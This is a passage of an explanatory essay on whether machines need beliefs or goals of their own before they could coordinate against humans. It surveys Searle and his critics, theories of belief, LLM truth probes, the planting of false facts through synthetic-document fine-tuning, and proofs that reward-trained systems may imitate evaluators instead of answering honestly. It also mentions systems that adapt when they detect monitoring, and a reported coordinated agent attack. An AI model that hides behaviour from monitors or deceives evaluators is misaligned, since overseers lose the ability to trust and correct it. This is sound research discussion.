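# Whether machines must develop their own beliefs and thoughts before they could coordinate against humans

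## The argument that machines without minds cannot turn on people

Philosophers, computer scientists and engineers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems could act together against people. Much of the disagreement is about what internal states a machine would need first. Some argue that machines could not do so without beliefs, desires and thoughts of their own, and that programmed systems have none.

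The American philosopher of mind John Searle made this argument in a much-discussed review of *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books of 9 October 2014. In the book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that machines far more capable than people might one day destroy humanity. Searle answered that this was no real danger, because "the machinery has no beliefs, desires, and motivations." He could easily imagine a person programming robots to kill, but he ruled out computers setting out to do it for reasons of their own.

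Searle died in September 2025, but writers still use his ideas. Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025) draws on them to distinguish computation in AI systems from human thought. In Mind Matters (2025), the AI researcher Erik Larson makes the related complaint that writers on rogue AI covertly rely on "a theory of mind" while claiming to discuss only optimisation.

### The argument step by step

The argument uses the everyday words "belief", "desire" and "intention" as philosophers do. A belief represents the world as being a certain way, and is true if the world is that way and false if it isn't. A desire represents an outcome and inclines whoever has it to bring that outcome about. An intention is a commitment to do something, usually formed from a desire and a belief. For example, a woman who wants milk and believes there is some in the fridge forms the intention to open it. Philosophers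 say that all three have intentionality, which means that they are about something, as the woman's belief is about the fridge. Despite how it sounds, the term has no special connection to doing things on purpose.

Searle did not number his steps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a reply published in January 2015, reprints the passages that matter. They come to this:

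1. To turn on people is to act intentionally, that is, to set out to harm or defy them.
2. Intentional action needs real beliefs and desires in whoever acts.
3. Real beliefs and desires need consciousness.
4. Running a computer program does not produce consciousness.

Therefore computers, however capable, will not turn on people.

The claims about intentional action are nearly true by definition. A rock that falls on a hiker has not turned on him, because the rock wanted nothing. The link between desire and consciousness is more contentious. Searle argued that to play chess and win, Garry Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing and that a knight was threatening his queen. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, was conscious of nothing, so in Searle's view it did not literally play chess. He stated the general principle in an exchange of letters with Luciano Floridi in The New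 York Review of Books. All information, he wrote, either occurs in conscious thought or exists in a derivative form in books, computers and the like, which mean something only because conscious people give them a meaning.

Searle based his claim that programs do not produce minds on a thought experiment he had published decades before. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, identifying them only by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside are passing in questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. *Is the brain's mind a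 computer program?* (1990) reduces the argument to three axioms: programs consist of formal rules for handling symbols, minds have contents that mean something, and handling symbols is not enough by itself to produce meaning. Searle concludes from these that a program is not enough to produce a mind.

The most common objection to the Chinese Room is that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rule book and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he would still not know which symbol means hamburger. David Cole's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Chinese Room Argument*, describes a subtler objection, that running the program might create a new mind with its own memories and opinions, distinct from the man's. His ignorance of Chinese would then not be evidence of what the new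 mind understands. Cole also notes that the 1980 argument was about understanding and does not directly support Searle's later conclusions about consciousness.

Even if the Chinese Room is convincing, it does not fully support the 2014 review's claim that computers have no beliefs, because the thought experiment is about programs and the claim is about machines. Searle himself insisted on this distinction. He held that a man-made machine could think if it duplicated the relevant causal powers of the brain, and in 1990 he called the prospect of artificial thinking systems "up for grabs." He even conceded that it was logically possible for a computer to give off consciousness as it gives off heat, though he thought the idea scientifically out of the question. The review's claim therefore also depends on a separate judgement that today's hardware produces nothing mental by itself. That judgement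 may well be right. The critics who answered the review mostly did not dispute it, because they thought Searle could be entirely right about it and still be wrong about the danger.

### Why Searle thought behaviour was not enough

Searle anticipated the objection that if a computer can fly a plane or win at chess, it does not matter whether it is conscious. He agreed that for many purposes it does not. But for a malicious superintelligence, he wrote, "it is important that the malicious motivation should be real," and he argued that it could not be real without consciousness.

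This argument rests on a distinction between duplicating a thing and simulating it. In a response in The Hedgehog Review (2014), the communication scholar Ned O'Gorman quotes Searle's illustration that an artificial heart duplicates what a heart does because it pumps blood, whereas a computer model of a heart only simulates the pumping. By the same reasoning, a computer model of malice contains no malice. Preston reconstructs a more radical argument, in which Searle claims that whether a physical process counts as handling symbols at all depends on how an observer chooses to describe it, so computation is not a feature that a machine has by itself.

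In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine presents with some sympathy the conclusion that a computer is no more likely to rebel than a table. Levine suggests that nervous systems do two jobs. They process information and control limbs and organs, which machines can also do, and they generate consciousness, and with it wanting and suffering, which no machine does. Because a computer wants nothing, it will not object if people rewrite its instructions to keep themselves in charge.

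The heart example supports the opposite conclusion, though, because the patient cares about whether the device pumps. A computer model of a bank robbery moves no money, but a program with access to a bank's systems moves real money regardless of what it understands or how an observer describes it. The comparison with a table fails for a similar reason, since a chess computer selects actions according to their likely results and a table does not. Levine is right that such a machine would have no objection to new instructions, but whether it would let anyone give them depends on which actions it selects.

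### What the critics replied

The mathematician Olle Häggström made the most careful attempt to refute Searle from Searle's own premises. In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, he accepts the Chinese Room for the sake of argument, along with Searle's admission that a program on a silicon chip might in principle reproduce all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a duplicate would need internal structures that function as beliefs and desires do in a person. Häggström calls these z-beliefs and z-desires, after "zombie", the philosophers' term for something that behaves like a person but feels nothing. People form new desires, so the duplicate would form new z-desires, and one of them could be to wipe out humanity. Searle could reject this conclusion only by withdrawing his admission.

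For readers who find brain duplicates far-fetched, Häggström turns to chess programs. Such a program assigns values to positions and adjusts the numbers behind those values by playing many fast games against versions of itself. It may come to rate certain positions highly when both its rooks are on the c-file, and then steer them there, although no programmer told it to. Searle would say that this is no real desire, but the opponent still has to deal with the rooks. Häggström sees the same pattern in Bostrom's imaginary machine, which is built to make as many paperclips as possible and works out that people would get in its way.

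The example proves slightly less than Häggström wants. The preference about rooks is new, but it serves the aim of winning, which people gave the program. The example therefore shows that a system can acquire unprogrammed subordinate goals without being conscious, but not that it can acquire an ultimate goal that nobody gave it.

Other critics objected to the word "malicious." Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, thinks Searle has matters backwards, since the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Self-driving cars, for example, are dangerous enough that Google has put great effort into making them safe, though nobody thinks they are malicious. Several of the hazards Hibbard lists also involve no malice. A machine might tamper with the source of approval that guides its actions, perhaps by changing the people who give that approval, or people who use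 powerful machines to compete with one another might grow careless.

MIRI also replies that Searle misread Bostrom, who takes no position in his book on whether a superintelligence would be conscious and says in a footnote that the question of true intentionality is irrelevant to his concerns. The feared system resembles a version of Deep Blue that rearranges the physical world instead of chess pieces. The argument holds whether or not one calls the outcomes it promotes its "goals". This also answers Larson, at least in part, because a claim that one can restate without mental terms does not covertly assume a theory of mind. MIRI's real-world example is the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty software made millions of automated trades in forty-five minutes in 2012 and lost the firm $440 million, a result nobody wanted. The case shows that harm does not require malice, but it has no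 bearing on whether a mindless system could pursue a harmful end with any persistence.

The same position appears in recent writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to be lethal, discuss it in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They separate three things that people mean by "conscious": real understanding, knowledge of oneself, and subjective experience. They use the word only for the last. They define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, and they guess that a superintelligence could have it without subjective experience, much as a robot arm works without the blood that a human arm needs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the point to oversight, arguing that a wholly unconscious system could be a risk if it can detect when people are monitoring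 it and adapt its behaviour accordingly.

### Whether the premises bear on behaviour

Searle's conclusion can mean two things. If turning on people means acting against them out of real malice, it follows from his premises that computers running programs will never do it. But we cannot infer from this how many people the computers will harm. If turning on people instead means behaving as an enemy would, by carrying out plans that injure them, concealing those plans and resisting interference, the argument needs a further premise that nothing could behave this way without real beliefs and desires. Searle never supplied that premise, and he could hardly have done so, since the Chinese Room works only if something that does not understand can behave like someone who does. In 1980 he said outright that a machine can match people at some task and have no intentionality whatever, and he gave his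 desk adding machine as an example.

A defender could try to supply the missing premise by arguing that consciousness lets people do things that no unconscious mechanism can do, such as plan far ahead or model what other people think. The Chinese Room argument does not support this premise, but MIRI concedes that nobody can rule it out, because nobody knows what consciousness is for, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe their own view as a guess. If the premise were true, it would protect people because unconscious machines would be incompetent at the relevant tasks. It therefore predicts that such machines will fail at those tasks, and each one they master counts against it.

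*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues that consciousness does matter to the danger. It warns that an AI that took itself to be conscious might conclude that morality requires favouring AIs over people, even to the point of killing everyone. A provably unconscious AI, justifiably convinced that it was unconscious, would have no such reason. The argument is worth taking seriously, but it depends on what the system concludes about itself. An unconscious machine that wrongly classed itself as conscious would act the same way.

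If Searle's premises hold, he can fairly claim that nobody should blame a computer or credit it with hatred. Floridi, whose book Searle had criticized harshly, agreed that digital systems cannot think or know, but still held that the pressing problem is what people's surroundings are enabling those systems to achieve. The critics have the stronger argument about harm, though they have not shown that any machine will turn on people, and Häggström's paperclip machine is a hypothetical device whose competence he takes for granted. They also leave one part of Searle's position unanswered. He allowed that robots might kill if a conscious mind had programmed them to, which suggests that a harmful aim has to come from somebody. That claim about where goals come from could be true whether or not machines feel anything.

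### Programs, trained networks and agents

That claim sounds more plausible for some machines than for others. People write every rule that a hand-coded program follows. The programs Searle discussed in 1980, which answered questions about short stories set in restaurants, were of this type, and the rule book in his Chinese Room represents such a program. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure changes gradually so that the outputs score better by some measure. People choose the measure and the examples, but they don't write the resulting rules, which are difficult to read from the numbers.

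Searle considered networks in 1990 and thought they posed no problem for his argument. He replaced his room with a gym full of English speakers, each doing the job of one node, and observed that nobody in the gym understands Chinese. Since one man with a rule book could carry out the same computation step by step, a network gains nothing over an ordinary program. As a claim about what computation can produce, this is consistent with the rest of his view, but it doesn't support another remark in the 2014 review, that people design computers to behave as if they had a psychology. People design the training of a trained network, and the resulting behaviour can surprise them.

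Most of the systems now in dispute are trained neural networks. A large language model (LLM) is one that engineers train first to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and carry out tasks. An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or command line, so it can take many steps towards a task without a person approving each one.

### Coordination, and four versions of the claim

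Searle wrote of computers rising up, but his argument doesn't depend on there being more than one, and joint action raises separate questions. Systems coordinate when their actions fit together to produce a result, and do so because each system depends on the others or on a shared cause. Two people carrying a sofa coordinate by adjusting to each other, while street lamps on one timer coordinate through a shared cause, without responding to one another.

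Coordination is against humans when it harms people or defies those in charge, whether by effect or by aim. If mining machines together drain a town's reservoir to cool their engines, they act against people by effect, because the harm is a by-product. If agents jointly disable the controls their operators could use to stop them, they act against people by aim, even if they do it only to finish an assigned job.

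The claim that machines must first have beliefs and thoughts of their own can then mean at least four things.

- The conscious-mind version is Searle's: machines need conscious beliefs and desires before they could coordinate against humans.
- The functional-belief version drops consciousness. It requires internal states that track how things are, respond to evidence and guide action, whether or not the machine feels anything.
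- The independent-goal version requires goals that nobody gave the machines. A goal here is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about across changing circumstances.
- The shared-intention version requires a joint plan that each participant knows to be joint, as conspirators have.

The objections to Searle count against only the conscious-mind version of the argument. Häggström's z-beliefs, for instance, are beliefs in the functional sense, so his reply is compatible with the functional-belief version and may even assume it. Someone can also accept that machines have functional beliefs but deny that they have any goals beyond those people set.

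All four versions claim that something is necessary for machines to coordinate against humans, so a single real case of such coordination without that thing would refute the version that requires it. Hundreds of AI agents jointly attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. This may be such a case, but whether it refutes any of the four versions depends on what the agents lacked.

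## When a machine counts as having a belief

Engineers can look for the internal states that the functional-belief version requires, but philosophers disagree about whether these states are enough for belief. Some think belief requires no particular internal state. Three machines illustrate the disagreement. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room gets colder than a set temperature. A chess program searches through possible continuations and picks the move that leads to the best positions. An LLM agent repairing software reads the files, runs the tests and edits the code until the tests pass.

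### Four accounts of belief

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if assuming that it has them is a good way to predict what it will do. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarises his argument, which starts from three methods of prediction. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts a rock's path from the laws of motion. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that a device will do what its makers designed it to do, as most people do with their computers. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe given its situation, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

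According to *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), Dennett holds that a machine has beliefs only if attributing them explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A thermostat fails this test because its simple design already explains everything it does, even though anyone can predict it perfectly by assuming that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder. A chess program's moves also follow from its code, but no opponent can work through the code during a game. An opponent who assumes that the program wants to win and has noticed the undefended bishop can often guess its next move. Similarly, a supervisor who assumes that an LLM agent believes the bug is in the date parser can predict which file it will open next.

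Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on jbkjr's essay that the past success of the intentional stance is too weak a basis for predictions of danger. Such predictions are about what a system will do in circumstances unlike any that people have seen, and past success alone is no reason to expect the stance to work there. jbkjr agreed that one would also need to know something about how the system works inside.

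Dispositionalists say that to believe something is to have certain tendencies, some of which may never show. For Robert Stalnaker, to believe that there is milk in the fridge is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if there were milk in the fridge and one's other beliefs were true. He likewise defines desire in terms of belief, so an observer has to work out both together. Eric Schwitzgebel adds dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised on finding the fridge empty, and treats a creature with only some of the usual dispositions as a borderline believer.

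The thermostat has hardly any of these tendencies, though it is hard to rule out on principle that it has beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that on Stalnaker's theory even a very simple learning program could have beliefs, if it responds to changes around it in ways that promote its goals. The chess program has a rich set of tendencies, but only during a game. The LLM agent has many of the tendencies to act and reason that a human programmer with the same belief would have. If it feels nothing, it is at best a borderline case of belief on Schwitzgebel's account.

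Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of representationalism, held that a belief is something like a sentence in the believer's head. For a system to have beliefs, its internal states must be capable of being true or false, they must cause things to happen, and the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them. One such generalisation is that people who want something, and believe an action will get it, tend to take that action. The thermostat's metal strip bends in the cold and closes a circuit, so one might say the strip represents the cold, but the thermostat has no other beliefs for that one to combine with.

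A chess program is a better candidate for having beliefs, because it stores the position of the pieces, and that record can be wrong and determines its moves. But some of the beliefs an opponent would attribute to it may not be stored anywhere. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. The program may have no component that represents discovered attacks, since its search may find each one separately. Dennett could count the pattern as evidence that the program believes such attacks are valuable, whereas Fodor would want to find that belief in the machine. Finding a belief in an LLM is difficult because its internal states are long lists of numbers.

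Donald Davidson required much more, arguing in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) that nobody can have a belief without the concept of belief, which includes the idea that a belief may be mistaken. A man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket and finds none is surprised because he realises that his belief was false. Davidson thought that creatures learn to distinguish what they believe from what is true only by interpreting one another's speech about a shared world. He therefore denied that dogs have beliefs, and the same reasoning excludes thermostats and chess programs.

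The LLM agent is harder to classify by Davidson's standard. It uses language, and when a test fails, it may write that its earlier assumption was wrong and try another. A follower of Davidson could reply that it has only learned how programmers write about their mistakes. The answer matters little for coordination, because wolves hunt in packs without meeting Davidson's standard.

### The case for language agents

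Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on most of the leading accounts of belief and desire, some AI systems already have both. They concentrate on language agents, which engineers build by putting an LLM inside a program with a memory and a planning routine. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town of such agents that Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each agent starts with a backstory in English. The program records what the agent observes as sentences in a file, and has the LLM rate their importance, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the day. One agent's backstory gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every resident, asked what they would like to do at the party and worked their suggestions into the plan.

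It would be very hard to explain why the agent had so many conversations without mentioning the party, so it counts as having beliefs on Dennett's account. It also has the tendencies that Stalnaker requires. It seems to meet Fodor's conditions too, because its memories are English sentences that are true or false and affect what it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agents have a language of thought, which is English. They accept that some accounts could exclude the agents, such as those that require conscious experience or define belief by the role scientific psychology finds it plays in humans.

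The argument from Fodor is the least secure of these. Searle would say that the sentences in the memory file, like those in a book, have only derived intentionality, which comes from their readers. One can answer that the file, unlike a book, directs behaviour even if nobody reads it. That is enough for belief in the functional sense, but it doesn't show that the meaning is the agent's own. In practice, the agent's behaviour also depends on a great deal of information that the LLM learned in training and that isn't in the file. If the file conflicts with what the LLM learned, reading the file won't show which one the agent will act on.

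Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the objection that their argument would also imply that characters in a novel have beliefs. An author could work out what each character would do from what that character believes and wants, much as the program does for the agents. They reply by comparing such characters to a marionette. A puppet may move exactly as a believer would, but the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain it. They suggest that something whose behaviour is explained in this way has no mental states of its own. This does not rule out beliefs in the Smallville agents, since nobody thought about each of their actions in advance.

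HKU Bulletin's *Does AI Have a Mind?* (2025) reports that Goldstein is unsure whether today's systems have beliefs and desires. Researchers can test AI for coherence and the ability to change its opinion, two of the features of belief that the article says it lacks.

### How a probe works

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that an LLM might track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. They reject the common argument that an LLM knows nothing, and so has no beliefs to test for, because all it does is predict the next word. They say this confuses what training selects for with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and people track the truth about many things because doing so helped them leave descendants.

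Economists often measure a person's beliefs by offering bets, but an LLM can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. Because researchers have complete access to an LLM's internal numbers, Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking there instead for a representation of truth, which they define as a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine the output.

The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that reads the network's internal state. An LLM turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers and changes that list step by step as it passes through the network's layers. To build a probe, researchers feed in many sentences that they know to be true or false and save the list at a chosen layer for the last word of each. They then fit a formula that separates the two groups. In a common version, the probe multiplies each number in the list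 h by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The weights w define a direction in the space of possible internal states. If each internal state were a list of only two numbers, one could plot every sentence as a point on a sheet of paper, and if the probe were successful, the true sentences would lie mostly towards one side. The probe uses only the internal state, not the sentence itself, which Herrmann and Levinstein compare to judging from a brain scan alone whether someone believes what they are considering.

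A probe can separate true sentences from false ones by detecting something that only correlates with truth, so Herrmann and Levinstein set out four standards for calling the representation it finds a belief. The first is accuracy, meaning the representation should generally match the facts. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a signal for how often people write a sentence would also match the facts fairly well. The second is coherence. For example, if the representation marks a sentence as true, it should mark the denial of that sentence as false. A signal for what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories could also be coherent, so they add uniformity, meaning the same representation should work across different subjects. Finally, the model must use the representation in producing its output. A system can meet each standard to different degrees, and the better it meets them, the more useful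 it is to speak of belief.

### Planting a false belief

Researchers can learn more about a belief if they know where it came from. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts in LLMs and measured how closely each one behaved like a fact the model had learned normally. Some were plausible, such as a claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. Others were absurd, such as a claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than its square.

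The researchers compared three methods, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. In the first, they stated the false fact in the prompt, using the most convincing of twenty versions. In the second, they edited the numbers in the network associated with the fact. In the third, synthetic document fine-tuning, an LLM wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents from an imaginary world in which the fact was true. The researchers then trained the model further on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

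The researchers tested whether the false fact changed how the model handled tasks that depended on it only indirectly. A model that has learned that cakes bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350, for example, should write different code for a smart oven and give a different estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Both the prompt and the synthetic documents usually changed the model's responses to such tasks, while direct editing did not.

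Those two methods gave different results when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models' beliefs. They told the models that their training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles. They also had a second LLM argue against the false fact over four turns of conversation. Models given the fact only in a prompt often gave it up, while those trained on synthetic documents usually kept it and often tried to persuade the second LLM that it was wrong. Probes also showed that the models trained on documents represented many of the planted facts much as they represented genuine knowledge.

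The gravity case meets some of the four standards better than others. The planted law's falsity doesn't count against it on accuracy, because that standard applies to the whole representation, which can be reliable in general and still mark one false sentence as true. The case does fairly well on use. The model applied the cube law in physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But Herrmann and Levinstein's strict standard requires the outputs to depend on the same representation that the probe reads, and testing that would require altering the representation to see whether the outputs change. The case is weakest on coherence. When Slocum and colleagues showed the model a text stating the cube law and asked it to find errors, it could identify the law as false. The evidence on uniformity is also unfavourable,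 because probes could distinguish planted claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world from genuine ones.

The model therefore did more than repeat a sentence about gravity, but it had something less than an ordinary belief. It came much closer to believing the plausible facts. This partly answers the complaint about coherence, at least for facts that fit with the rest of what a model has learned.

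*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a method between the two. It trains models on synthetic documents, each preceded by a prompt stating the relevant fact, so that a model learns to treat whatever such a prompt states as true. These beliefs were stronger than those from a prompt alone, but the models still gave them up when someone argued against them over several turns. This suggests that the depth of a belief depends on how the model acquired it.

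### Predicting decisions from one number

Dennett's account suggests a different test, one that ignores the machine's internal workings. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether a single number for how strongly an LLM believes something is enough to predict what it will do across a range of tasks. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models three kinds of problem, with 500 cases of each: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment gave the higher result.

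The model received 16 separate requests for every case. In three it had to estimate a probability, each time in a different format, and in the other thirteen it had to make a decision. Twelve of the decisions came in sets of three that should get the same answer. In the first request of one set, for example, the model had to screen a patient if the chance of disease was at least 20 per cent. In the second, it had to decide whether to screen given that missing a case was four times as bad as a needless screening. In the third, it could accept a bet that won four points if the patient was ill and lost one if not. Someone who only wants the best average result would say yes to all three if the chance of disease was above 20 per cent and no if it was below.

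Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each case has a hidden degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, and that the chance of a yes to decision j depends on z alone:

ln[P(yes) / (1 − P(yes))] = α_j + β_j · ln[z / (1 − z)], with β_j greater than zero

The constant α_j affects how high z must be before the model is more likely to say yes than no, and β_j controls how sharply its answers change around that point. Because β_j is positive, a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. The constants were estimated on some of the cases. On new cases, z was calculated from the three probability answers alone and used to predict the thirteen decisions, then calculated from the decisions alone and used to predict the probability answers.

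This worked well for the most capable models. The concordance index, which measures how often the predictions put cases in the right order, was between 0.8 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predictions also accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. They stayed accurate for kinds of problem and wordings of the decision that Smolin and Wilder had left out when estimating the constants. For the best models, the answer to one plain request for a probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models did much worse, and they often acted only at a higher probability if the decision was worded as a bet.

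These results are good evidence that strong LLMs are coherent about a narrow type of question, where the answer is yes or no and the decision takes a single step. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that LLMs have beliefs. Caution is also warranted because a simple medical risk calculator, which turns age and blood pressure into a probability and compares it with a threshold, would pass the test perfectly. Dennett could say that we understand the calculator better through its design. Fodor would want to know what is inside the LLM before agreeing that it differs from the calculator in any important way.

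The study is also relevant to whether an LLM can change its mind. Smolin and Wilder had two models each write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. This kind of belief therefore depends partly on the trained model and partly on the particular run, and two runs of the same model can reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

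If coordinating against people requires only belief in the functional sense, today's stronger LLMs probably meet that requirement on many subjects, so it offers little reassurance about them. Whether anyone can find out what a particular system believes is a separate question.

### Why the same behaviour fits different beliefs

Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two helps to work out the third. If a dog that likes meat walks to the kitchen, its owner can guess that it thinks there is meat there. This works because people already know roughly what dogs want. With LLMs, researchers are unsure about the goals as well as the beliefs, so they have to infer both from the action.

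Suppose a system recommends screening whenever the odds of disease, multiplied by how many times worse it is to miss a case than to screen needlessly, exceed one. A second system puts the odds half as high for every patient but treats missing a case as twice as bad relative to needless screening. The two systems will make the same decision about every patient, so an observer cannot tell from any number of these decisions which system thinks disease is more likely and which is more concerned about missing it.

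Smolin and Wilder avoid the problem by stating the costs in many of their requests and using the model's reported probability as the measure of its belief. That is reasonable if the model accepts the stated costs and reports its probabilities sincerely, but both are in doubt when deception is suspected.

One can judge what people believe by comparing what they say with what they do. Someone who says the ice is safe but won't walk on it probably doesn't believe it's safe. Smith and colleagues point out that a chatbot's only actions are more text. If it contradicts itself, it may be unclear which statement reflects its belief. The context can also change the belief itself. After they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They took this to be a real change of belief rather than a lie, though changed beliefs, lies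 and role-play are hard to tell apart.

Agents that use tools give observers more evidence about what they believe. If an agent reports that a file is harmless but opens it only inside a sealed test environment, its actions are evidence against its report. Smith and colleagues suggest studying such agents for this reason, but warn that behaviour in realistic settings also has more possible explanations. Some vagueness about beliefs would remain, as it does with people. If someone says they left their keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.

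### Training a machine to report its beliefs

A more direct approach would be to train the system to say what it believes. AI safety researchers call the problem of doing this "eliciting latent knowledge", where "latent" means hidden from the people asking. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that one family of solutions cannot be guaranteed to work.

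They describe the world as a set of variables linked by cause and effect, and the system's beliefs as its own model of those links. An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it gives the value that the system's own model makes most probable, given what the system observes. So if o is what the system observes, the answer y to a question about Y is honest when

P_system(Y = y | o) ≥ P_system(Y = y′ | o) for every alternative y′

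A referee who trusts a linesman and repeats his mistake is honest, because he says what he believes, but not truthful, because the call is wrong. Friedl and colleagues show that honesty and truthfulness coincide in sufficiently capable systems with enough information, which makes it tempting to reward correct answers and hope for honesty.

The people or programs that reward a system during training can judge only what they can check. Suppose engineers train a system to say whether code is correct, and an expert judges all the training examples correctly. One system might learn to say whether the code works, while another might learn to say what the expert would think. Both would give the same answers throughout training and differ only later, on code with a flaw too subtle for the expert to notice.

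Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that is good enough at earning reward will give the evaluator's answer instead of its own. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that imitates the evaluator, provided that training doesn't favor some equally successful systems over others.

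The second result is more general. It shows that dishonesty is possible under those conditions, but does not estimate how likely it is. Real training methods may well favour some successful systems over others, such as simpler ones, and nobody knows whether that would favour honesty. The proofs assume that the system has beliefs, so they cannot be evidence that LLMs have them. They also assume that the system divides the world into the same variables as its developers do, and that it is never wrong about what it observes. The first result further depends on an earlier theorem about what capable agents must learn about their surroundings, and on the system's answers affecting nothing but its reward.

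The results are still discouraging for anyone hoping to learn what a group of agents believes by asking them. An agent that had learned to imitate its evaluator might well report probabilities that fitted its decisions and do well on Smolin and Wilder's test. The proofs cover training that depends only on behaviour, so they do not rule out using a probe to reward honesty directly. But to know that such a probe works, researchers would need clear examples of systems saying what they do not believe, and Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has such examples for the deliberate kind of deception that matters most.

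## What makes a belief or goal a machine's own rather than its programmer's

A machine can have beliefs in the functional sense without having formed them independently. Slocum and colleagues, for example, planted a belief about gravity in their model. So a person can accept that machines have beliefs and goals and still insist that all of them belong to the people who built or trained the machines. On that view, machines will not turn against people unless somebody wants them to. Searle's critics left this part of his position unanswered.

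Roughly, a belief or goal is a system's own if the system's learning and reasoning, rather than a programmer's code or the current prompt, produced it and keep it in place. Philosophers disagree about what else is required.

### The claim that nothing comes out that nobody put in

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of the powers of the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. The engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she wrote in *Notes by the Translator*, and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

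Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, replied to Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He said machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. That proves little, since the result of a long sum can surprise whoever set it up. But Turing also asked who could be certain that their own original work was not just the growth of a seed that teaching had planted. He proposed building a machine that would start out like a child and be educated with rewards and punishments. He expected that its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it.

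By 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a program that learned to play checkers. It looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it found. The score was a sum of features, such as how many pieces each side had, each multiplied by a weight. As the program played, it adjusted the weights and swapped features in and out of the sum from a list Samuel had written. After eight or ten hours of play, it was a better player than he was.

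The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in Science in May 1960, that machines that learn may develop strategies nobody foresaw, and do it fast enough to baffle their programmers. Arthur Samuel wrote a rebuttal for the September issue, which is excerpted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, and it has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derives from them by following the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines do.

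Samuel's position is consistent with the fact that his own program had beaten him. Like Häggström's chess program, it found new strategies for an aim that a person had given it. Samuel can therefore be right that a machine's aims come from people even if Wiener is right that it can find new strategies.

Samuel's last step is much weaker. If a person's will depends on a brain that genes and upbringing have shaped, then whatever comes out of people was also put in by something else. That would not make the will an illusion, and most people would still call their ambitions their own. So an outside source isn't enough to show that a goal belongs to somebody else.

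### What training changes

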